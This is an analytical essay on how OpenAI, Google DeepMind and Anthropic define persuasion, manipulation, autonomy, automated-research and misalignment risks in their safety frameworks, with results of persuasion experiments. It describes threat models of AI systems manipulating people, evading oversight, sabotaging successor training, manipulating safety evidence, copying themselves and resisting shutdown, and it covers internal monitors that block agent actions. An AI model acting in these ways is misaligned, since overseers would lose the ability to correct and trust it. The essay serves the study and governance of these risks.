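On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk domains. On 22 September, Google DeepMind added a domain for harmful manipulation. The difference came mostly from what each company requires of a risk before listing it, and little from their products, since both make chatbots that will argue with a user at length. A biological weapon can plainly kill thousands of people, but anyone who wants persuasion on the same list has to explain how talk could do damage on that scale and why nobody could undo it in time.

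### OpenAI's list of December 2023

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, had four domains: cyber, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI described them as the smallest set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. Persuasion was a prominent concern for OpenAI at the time. In a statement to the US Senate, OpenAI's Aleksander Madry named "individualized persuasion" first among four priority risks. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*).

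OpenAI defined each persuasion level by the kind of human work that a model could replace. Strong persuasion, such as a long one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, is scarce because it takes people a lot of effort. A model that matched such work could produce it at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's output can match | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little effect |
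| Medium | An opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Nothing human: it can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Could be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

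OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated High or below. A High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release just as a High rating for weapons would.

But the higher levels were hard to test. Although researchers can compare a model's essay with a newspaper column by showing each to a few hundred readers, they can't recruit a sample of country-wide change agents for a similar comparison. It would also be unethical to persuade volunteers to seriously harm themselves.

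OpenAI also wrote that the list was almost certainly incomplete. It set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks nobody had yet thought to track. Staff would keep checking whether the list needed another category, follow new research and watch for actual misuse of the company's products. The workstream had no thresholds of its own, so it couldn't have delayed a release, but it made somebody responsible for looking for risks outside the list.

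### The five criteria

Version 2 of the framework, in April 2025, introduced explicit criteria for what belongs on the list. OpenAI now fully tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI based these five criteria partly on a framework from Meta.

A capability that meets OpenAI's criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI sets thresholds for it, measures it for each release the framework covers, and must have safeguards ready when a model reaches a threshold. A capability that doesn't meet the criteria can still become a Research Category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. Some Research Categories are capabilities OpenAI doesn't yet understand well enough to measure rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. OpenAI develops threat models and tests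 for Research Categories, publishes summaries where it can, and passes the findings to its Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend changes to the framework.

OpenAI put persuasion in neither group because, it said, "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criteria they fail, but it's possible to make a reasonable guess from the definitions.

A risk is plausible only if someone can describe a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm. OpenAI had described the start of several such chains in 2023, including manipulated elections and stolen secrets, but a chain must also end in severe harm. A manipulated electorate might choose a government that starts a war, or frightened savers might empty a country's banks. Both are imaginable, although a war would depend on so many other people's decisions that it would be hard to say what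 the model had contributed.

To be measurable, a risk needs tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Persuasion only partly meets this requirement. Researchers can measure how much a conversation changes people's opinions by surveying them before and after, but a shift of ten points on a survey scale gives little indication of whether a severe harm, such as a bank failure, would follow.

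Under OpenAI's definition, a stolen election isn't a severe harm unless it leads to mass casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits this definition poorly, because most of OpenAI's reasons for its High and Critical levels in 2023 were political. But the older definition of catastrophe was only slightly looser. It required the same economic damage, or severe harm to "many individuals", so the stricter definition can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion.

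A risk is net new if nobody could have caused the same outcome with the tools available in 2021, taking into account the scale, the cost and who is doing it. There is a good case that persuasion qualifies. Although propaganda is old, most groups in 2021 could not afford to hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters. This argument relies on the same idea of cheap labour that OpenAI used for its 2023 scale.

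The last criterion requires that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible remedy exists. Persuasion often works slowly enough for opponents to reply, journalists to investigate and voters to change their minds. A bank run is an exception because it can be over in days. On this reading, persuasion most clearly fails the severity criterion and the last one, while a pandemic would easily meet both.

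### Where OpenAI moved the risk

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle persuasion through other means, including its Model Spec (published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, such as covert campaigns to sway public opinion. According to the framework, many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI's examples are its work with C2PA, a group that focuses on showing where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

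Labels on the origin of content help against fake photographs, but they help less in a private conversation with a chatbot, where the user may know that the other party is a machine. The measures also differ from a Tracked Category because none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model.

Their success depends on how models behave. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports August 2025 results for four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The models tried to persuade almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial subjects, and less often on plainly harmful ones. Newer GPT and Claude models showed more restraint, while Gemini showed less. The results count attempts, not successes, and arguing one side of a controversy does not necessarily break a rule against political manipulation.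 Still, they suggest that the models' own restraint was a weak safeguard in 2025.

OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion domain under other headings. Social engineering, or tricking people into giving access or information, became part of the Research Category on long-range autonomy, and deception became part of the one on undermining safeguards. OpenAI also covers manipulation again in a document it wrote to comply with the law, though version 2 of the framework has no heading for it.

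### The case against removal

The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, published on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because the company's concerns about it are "mundane and reversible". Its author doesn't expect the threat to stay that way as models improve, and adds that a sufficiently persuasive model might also be able to convince other AI systems. This objection has some force, because most remedies for persuasion rely on people noticing that they have been misled, and a very persuasive model would influence that judgement.

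OpenAI's answer, as far as the framework gives one, is that other teams handle harms below its bar, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. There is also a practical argument for dropping persuasion. OpenAI had no way to test for a country-wide change agent, so it would have had to base a High rating largely on opinion, and that rating could have blocked a release.

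These arguments are better reasons not to make persuasion a Tracked Category than not to make it a Research Category. OpenAI created Research Categories for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for tracking but might contribute to severe harm, and it included nuclear weapons even though it can't study them fully. A model that could persuade its overseers to relax their controls would weaken the safeguards against every tracked risk, and OpenAI lists weakening safeguards as one reason to make a capability a Research Category. Including persuasion would have committed the company to studying it without setting a threshold for it.

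*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* also objects to the removal of the heading for unknown unknowns. It argues that the old framework treated unidentified risks as a threat in their own right, whereas OpenAI now revises the framework once a risk becomes known. OpenAI still promises to review its Tracked Categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant, using its own research and outside experts, but that review starts with a capability somebody has already noticed.

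### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not persuasion (Google DeepMind, 2024). Version 3.0 added harmful manipulation in September 2025 as a form of misuse, alongside cyber and CBRN weapons. Both companies presented their revisions as a way to focus. When OpenAI dropped persuasion, it wrote of concentrating on "the specific risks that matter most", and Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats.

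A model reaches Google's threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" by talking with people, and if this results in additional expected harm at a severe scale.

This wording follows from Google's practice of setting each threshold at the smallest set of capabilities that a path to severe harm requires. In an invented example, a criminal group offers savers a free financial chatbot and uses it to start a run on a bank. The model would have to change what a large share of the savers believe about the bank and get them to withdraw their money, because a bank can survive a few withdrawals. It wouldn't have to write software or fake a video, so neither ability belongs in the threshold.

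If Google included an ability that the path didn't require, a model without it could cause the harm while remaining below the threshold. If Google left out a required ability, it would flag models that couldn't cause the harm.

Google's domain is narrower than the one OpenAI dropped. Google DeepMind (2026) says the threshold covers changes in belief and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". OpenAI's 2023 scale also covered articles and other material that people read without talking to a model. Using a model to write thousands of fake news stories could have been a concern under OpenAI's old domain, but it wouldn't fit Google's description.

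Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and says it may revise the threshold significantly. The definition refers to "identified" high-stakes contexts without listing them, and people could disagree about how much change counts as substantial, which leaves more to Google's own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the April 2026 version, welcomes that update overall but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

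Although the manipulation threshold is exploratory, Google attached rules to it in version 3.0 for deciding whether a manipulation risk is acceptable. If a model reaches the threshold, Google has to review a safety case before releasing the model to outsiders. The misalignment thresholds in that version were also exploratory, but they had no such rules.

Google accepts that harm from persuasion is slower and that society has its own defences, and it gives these as reasons for not recommending more expensive security for the model's files. Under OpenAI's criterion that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, the same points are grounds for leaving a risk off the list. The two companies could therefore agree on all the facts about manipulation and still produce different lists.

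### Google DeepMind's tests with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) two months after version 3.0 of the framework. The report covers four risk domains, including manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain how the model was tested for manipulation and give fuller results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

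The researchers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. A rational persuader offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine, while a manipulator gets around the listener's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation is wrong even when it fails, because it doesn't respect the person's capacity to decide. It does further harm if it leads the person to act against their own interests. They therefore measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much people changed.

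They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. Its instructions were to use manipulative tactics in half of the conversations, and not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation in the other half.

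Afterwards, participants could act on their views by signing a petition, giving part of their bonus to a campaign group, staking money on an investment plan or paying for a trial of a food supplement. They learned only at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

| Subject | Change in beliefs, compared with the cards | Change in actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
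| Public policy | Larger with both versions of the model | More people signed the petition; no significant difference in donations |
| Finance | Larger with both versions; the manipulative one strengthened existing beliefs most | More people staked their bonus; no significant difference in requests for an adviser |
| Health | The manipulative version reversed more beliefs; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant difference |

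The results for health may partly reflect the cards, which were reviews from other users. People may have found these more convincing than the analysts' opinions in the finance study. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training limited what it would say.

In the policy study, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3 per cent of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden goal, but the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on an outside group were associated with more change in belief. These correlations are tentative, because the researchers tested many of them without correcting for chance findings. But they suggest that developers can't estimate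 a model's influence by counting manipulative phrases in its transcripts, which would be far cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so a developer that tested only in Britain and America could misjudge the effect elsewhere.

The studies show that Gemini 3 Pro could change beliefs, and sometimes behaviour, under laboratory conditions. That isn't enough to decide whether it reached Google's threshold, which requires additional expected harm at a severe scale. No participant risked more than a few pounds or dollars, and the experiments provide no way to estimate large-scale harm from such small losses, so Google has to rely on judgement.

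The cards are also a weak comparison. They fit Google's baseline of a world without generative AI, but in that world someone who wanted to manipulate the public could still hire salespeople, canvassers or confidence tricksters.

### Models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people of this kind. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They first published their results in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September. Several of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

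In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a 100-point scale, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes with a person or a model, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

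The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. In most groups, the best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the subjects themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on attitudes, in points | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | A sample chosen to represent the UK | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | The best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
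| 19 canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 debaters | At least semi-finalists in major international competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Had practised against the model that beat them and seen what it would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human estimate was higher than the models' average. Debaters did slightly better with coaching, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

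The models' advantage seems to have come from writing more text, faster. They wrote replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits. Across all the groups, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

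In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. People who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the control group. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

Most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared by September 2026. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable lasting effect on donations.

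### The criteria in the light of the experiments

If OpenAI had kept its 2023 scale, it would have had to decide whether these results justified a High rating. It couldn't have released a model that it still rated High with safeguards in place. Models clearly exceeded the Medium standard of a conversation with a typical person. They were well short of Critical, because only 48 per cent of participants who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to a model. High is harder to judge, because a debating champion isn't necessarily a country-wide change agent, which was the standard for that rating.

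The experiments are most relevant to one of the five criteria in version 2, whether the risk is net new. The randomly chosen laypeople received basic pay of £12 an hour. At that rate, a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £2.8 million in wages. A government or a large political party could have paid that in 2021, but a small extremist group probably couldn't. A model would give such a group more persuasive conversations for much less money. The group would still have to find a million people willing to chat for that long, which Hackenburg and colleagues point out is hard outside a paid survey.

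The experiments also show that researchers can measure persuasion reliably enough to rank models against experts, but these measurements may be a poor guide to severe harm. A developer testing a model before release would record an effect of about 13 points and couldn't wait ten months to learn that less than two points would remain.

The evidence supports the plausibility of one step, from a conversation to a changed mind or a small payment. People appear to be trying to exploit this step already, as Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports of political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI to hold two-way conversations with the public. The later steps, from changed minds to mass casualties or economic collapse, are as uncertain as they were in April 2025. The experiments also don't establish severity, because they don't show whether a persuader who can get 21 pence from a stranger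 could get their life savings.

The follow-up survey gives limited support to OpenAI's view that the harm is not irremediable, since the effect mostly faded by itself. Participants had only one conversation on each subject in a given experiment, while many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Fading also matters less when the manipulator can choose the moment, because swinging a vote or starting a bank run would require the effect to last only a day.

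Warnings may make chatbots less persuasive. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to move people towards a negative belief, across eight topics. People who saw warnings about its manipulative tactics during the conversation shifted by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 for people who saw none. Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to have this effect, according to research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues. A company could build such warnings into its own chatbot, but a group running a covert campaign on a model it controls would have no reason to switch them on.

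## Autonomy: redrawn as automated AI research and misalignment

OpenAI's 2023 list also included model autonomy, a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI dropped this heading in April 2025 along with persuasion, but for a different reason. It had concluded that autonomy covered several risks that needed separate treatment. A model that can work alone for days might carry out a cyberattack, copy itself to rented computers and resist attempts to shut it down, or do the research that produces its successor. A tester who checked for one of these abilities could easily miss the others.

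Google DeepMind and Anthropic also started with autonomy, and both had dropped it as a separate domain by 2026. All three companies now have thresholds for automated AI research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also have thresholds for misalignment, and both pay particular attention to models used inside the company.

### How OpenAI divided the domain

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) divides the old domain into three aspects: AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Only self-improvement became a Tracked Category. OpenAI described the risk from self-improvement as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which are three of its five criteria for tracking. The fear is that AI could improve too fast for anyone to keep track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI says it uses different tests for self-improvement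 than for the other two aspects.

OpenAI made those two Research Categories because it thought their threat models were still too immature for tracking, though it said they could qualify later. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a serious cyberattack. If a model with this ability also reaches High in a Tracked Category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against the model causing that category's harm without a malicious user. The report can include evidence that the model can't carry out the harmful task autonomously, so autonomy can still influence a release decision even though it has no threshold.

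Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, pay for its own operation and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. The definition excludes models that do this with abilities from a Tracked Category, so a model that copied itself to new servers by hacking them would presumably fall under the cyber category. OpenAI's listed response is to make autonomous replication and adaptation a Tracked Category. If OpenAI waited until a model had the ability, it would be writing the thresholds after they were needed.

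A model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent that outperforms human scientists or by a new generation of models taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace that lasts for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a step as large as the one from its model o1 to o3 in four weeks, which implies that such a step would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

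### Google DeepMind's merged domain

Autonomy was one of the four domains in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). A model would reach the threshold if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google treated this as a form of misuse, in which a malicious person would set the model to work and its ability to expand would make the damage hard to contain.

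Machine-learning research was a separate domain with two levels. A model reached the first if it could significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. It reached the second if it could automate the whole research process for a fraction of the cost of human labour. Google mentioned misaligned AI only as something it might add later.

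Google DeepMind added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate, to its framework in version 2.0 (February 2025). Version 3.0 (September 2025) had an exploratory domain for misalignment. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) combined this domain with machine-learning research.

The change log records the merger but doesn't explain it, and it lists the earlier versions only by date. The outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, suggests that the two risks may have similar threat models and need similar safeguards. This is plausible, since a model that does much of a laboratory's research can influence how the laboratory trains its next model. Monitoring that would catch a misaligned model in this position is also useful against an employee who misuses the model.

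| Threshold in version 3.1 | What puts a model there | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and Situational Awareness (Tracked Capability Level) | It knows enough about its situation, and can evade basic oversight well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Periodic assessments of the misalignment risk, with extra safeguards if internal use would otherwise be too risky |
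| Research acceleration level 1 (Critical Capability Level) | Its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | A safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |
| Research automation level 1 (Critical Capability Level) | It can fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | A safety case before external release or high-risk internal use |

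High-risk internal use includes building the company's security systems and automating its AI research. None of the three thresholds refers to a model copying itself or renting hardware. Google mentions self-copying only in passing, when it says that its protections against theft would also help prevent it.

Google's thresholds for automated AI research have changed too. In 2024, the first level depended on what a model "could" do if the laboratory deployed it widely, with a threefold speed-up as an example. The level that replaced it requires the speed-up to have already happened, and gives no number. Google can still use tests to warn that a model is getting close, but testing a model before anyone uses it can't show that it has crossed this threshold. The upper level is now easier to reach in one respect, because a model no longer has to be much cheaper than the people it replaces.

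Google DeepMind recommends less security for the acceleration level than for full automation because it expects the acceleration to come from models built into the company's tools and working methods. Someone who stole only the model would therefore get less of the benefit.

### Why Google added a lower tier

A model can mislead its supervisors without being a brilliant researcher. If Google's only thresholds in this domain concerned research, a model that was mediocre at research but good at evading oversight would fall below both. Google considers a model below every threshold an acceptable risk for further development and release, so the company would have no formal reason to examine that model more closely.

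Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels because significant risks may appear at lower capabilities than severe ones. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers stealth and situational awareness. Google describes the second as a baseline above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. Unlike an alert threshold, a Tracked Capability Level marks a risk that needs managing even if the model never becomes more capable.

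Google also doesn't require a safety case for the lower tier. It can accept the risk from a stealthy model if it concludes either that the safeguards are good enough or that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The second conclusion depends on tests of the model's behavior, which a stealthy model can distort more easily than most models can.

The outside reviewer, a member of GovAI, welcomes the new tier but considers the stealth threshold vague, because it's unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide that a model has reached it. The phrase "cannot rule out" also makes the result depend on the quality of Google's evidence, since better tests could show that the same model is below the threshold. The reviewer also points out that Google's two thresholds for weapons differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that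 the framework doesn't explain the boundary between them.

### Anthropic's repeated revisions

Anthropic began in September 2023 with a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation that would have triggered stronger safeguards if reached. It has revised this part of its policy many times since. The reasons in the table come from the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the list of updates on its website (Anthropic, 2026).

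| Version | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replication became a "checkpoint", which prompted more tests but no automatic safeguards | The threshold had been a first attempt while Anthropic studied the threats, and it no longer thought abilities at that level required stronger safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Progress could outpace Anthropic's ability to evaluate new risks, and might be an early sign that AI could automate other research |
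| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels for AI research instead of one | To clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled progress | Readers had noticed that the wording could also mean doubled productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Progress must also be fast by historical standards | A constant or slowing pace would be weak evidence that progress was about to accelerate |

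The lower of the two levels in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the upper was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic could rule out both levels with a simpler test, by showing that a model couldn't handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

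Within a year, the lower level had become difficult to rule out. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but admitted that such decisions were getting harder and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

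Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has no threshold for entry-level research, but it has one for research that would compress two years of AI progress into one year and another for opportunities for sabotage. A sceptic could say that Anthropic removed a threshold just as its models were approaching it. In the company's favour, it had already stopped relying on that threshold alone, and its new Risk Reports must cover sabotage risk regardless of how good a model is at research. But readers can no longer learn from the policy when a model can replace a junior researcher.

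### Anthropic's two present thresholds

Anthropic now calls the sabotage threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act independently and conceal their actions. Together, these features must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply at first mostly to models used inside AI companies, where they could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

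This threshold depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. The same model could be below it in a sealed test environment and above it once a company lets it edit the code that trains other models. A developer could cross the threshold by changing its employees' permissions, without any further training.

Anthropic's own operations already have some of these features. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks. Staff see about 50 of those. A blocked action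 isn't necessarily an attempt at sabotage, and the figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

The threshold for automated research formally covers any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy and robotics. For now, Anthropic's evaluations for this threshold cover only AI research, because the company considers this field easier to assess and better suited to its models' strengths, and because faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other threats sooner.

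A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if the rate of AI progress doubles and automated research is probably the reason.

### What doubled progress means

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) adds an example that shows why the doubling is larger than it sounds. If developers use three times as much computing power to train their best models in a normal year, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of it, the effective scale of training grows ninefold (3 × 3). Two years at that rate make it 81 times larger (9 × 9). If developers fit those two years of progress into one, the yearly growth is therefore 81-fold, rather than the 18-fold that comes from doubling nine.

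Version 2.1 of the policy, an earlier version, used the same method with a higher starting figure. Anthropic estimated that effective scale had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. It multiplied 4.2 for computing power by 2.8 for algorithms and by 3, an informal estimate, for improvements made after the main training. Two years of such growth in one would be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The gap between 81 and 1,000 comes entirely from different assumptions about a normal year's growth.

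Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress. If each improvement to a model takes four days of programming and then six days of experiments, AI that makes programming four times as fast cuts the total from ten days to seven, so progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Similarly, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more of Anthropic's code, the time people needed to review it became the limiting factor.

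The July 2026 revision addressed the case where AI keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, perhaps because easy ideas had run out, but AI research tools kept it at ninefold. The tools have then doubled the rate, because ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth (3 × 3) in one year. Under version 3.1, that could have met the numerical condition. In version 3.4, Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period it has seen without significant help from AI. If growth in that period was ninefold a year, the condition would now require 81-fold growth (9 × 9) a year.

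Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic, self-reinforcing improvement, which a steady pace doesn't show. But AI could be doing most of the work of maintaining that pace, with people understanding less and less of it, without meeting the numerical condition. Anthropic would then have to rely on its other criterion, whether models could replace its whole research staff, or on the misalignment threshold. It concedes that the acceleration threshold has been difficult to define and that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be worth adding. Google's lower tier is an example, although it concerns stealth rather than research.

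### Evidence from a company's own research

A company can check whether AI speeds up AI research by looking at its own research, as Google's framework allows, whereas biology tests must rely on substitutes. This evidence covers the whole job, including the meetings, failed experiments and waiting times that a set of programming tasks leaves out.

But this evidence comes late. OpenAI's second sign of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If OpenAI needed three months to be sure, it would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Anthropic can act earlier because its definition covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed.

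The cause of a faster pace is also hard to identify. A company might speed up because it hired more people or bought more computers, and nobody can rerun the year without AI to compare. Anthropic requires only that automated research be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. This lowers the burden of proof but still leaves Anthropic to judge what is plausible.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a new measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under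 close direction, and more than 90 per cent of the work was at that level or higher. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. In a system card from the same month, it reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

These two findings are compatible because the index measures who does the work, while the threshold concerns how much faster AI improves as a result. Suppose, generously, that the 26 per cent of work led by Claude used to take 26 per cent of the time and now takes none. If everything else stayed the same, research would take 74 per cent as long as before and go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, the rest of the work would also have to take about a third less time. Claude helps with most of that work and might save that much time,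 but experiments still need computers and people still have to review the results.

The index's rapid rise is still a reason for concern. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it, and any effect on the next generation of models may take longer to appear.

### The developer as its own examiner

The obvious objection is that Anthropic makes the model, defines the threshold, keeps the records and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Finding that it has would bring new obligations and could cause alarm, so the company has an incentive to look for other explanations of a faster pace. Its incentives for the 26 per cent figure are less clear, since a high number might both impress investors and worry regulators.

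Claude's ratings of its own work could also be skewed, either deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic's policy warns in general terms that once AI has largely automated research, AI systems might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be good at deception. It says developers should then consider whether an AI system has manipulated key evidence. A model that reads workplace messages could overestimate its share of the work by mistake if people do much of their thinking without writing it down.

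Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic will publish its new measures regularly, so outsiders can at least follow the trend. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to its staff's. These evaluators could rate a sample of the work records themselves and compare the results with Claude's. The twofold threshold would be harder for them to check, because they couldn't observe the pace of research without AI either.

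The policy also provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports by organisations with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic asks these reviewers to publish their findings, including any disagreements. But a review is mandatory only if Anthropic concludes that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and also removes important information from the public report. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, no review would be required, even though this is the mistake an outsider would most need to catch.

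As a partial remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, has been able since April 2026 to request a review even when the threshold has not been crossed. At least 200 employees also see each Risk Report without redactions, and they can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Google's commitments are weaker. Under its framework, the company may involve outside experts, but according to the GovAI review, the framework doesn't specify when they would take part or what information they would receive.

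## Cyber: when models outgrow the tests

Cyber has been a more stable heading than persuasion or autonomy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both included it in their first frameworks and still did in 2026. The cyber tests have lasted much less well. When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it retired the exercises it had used to decide whether to rate a model High, because they had become saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be useful.

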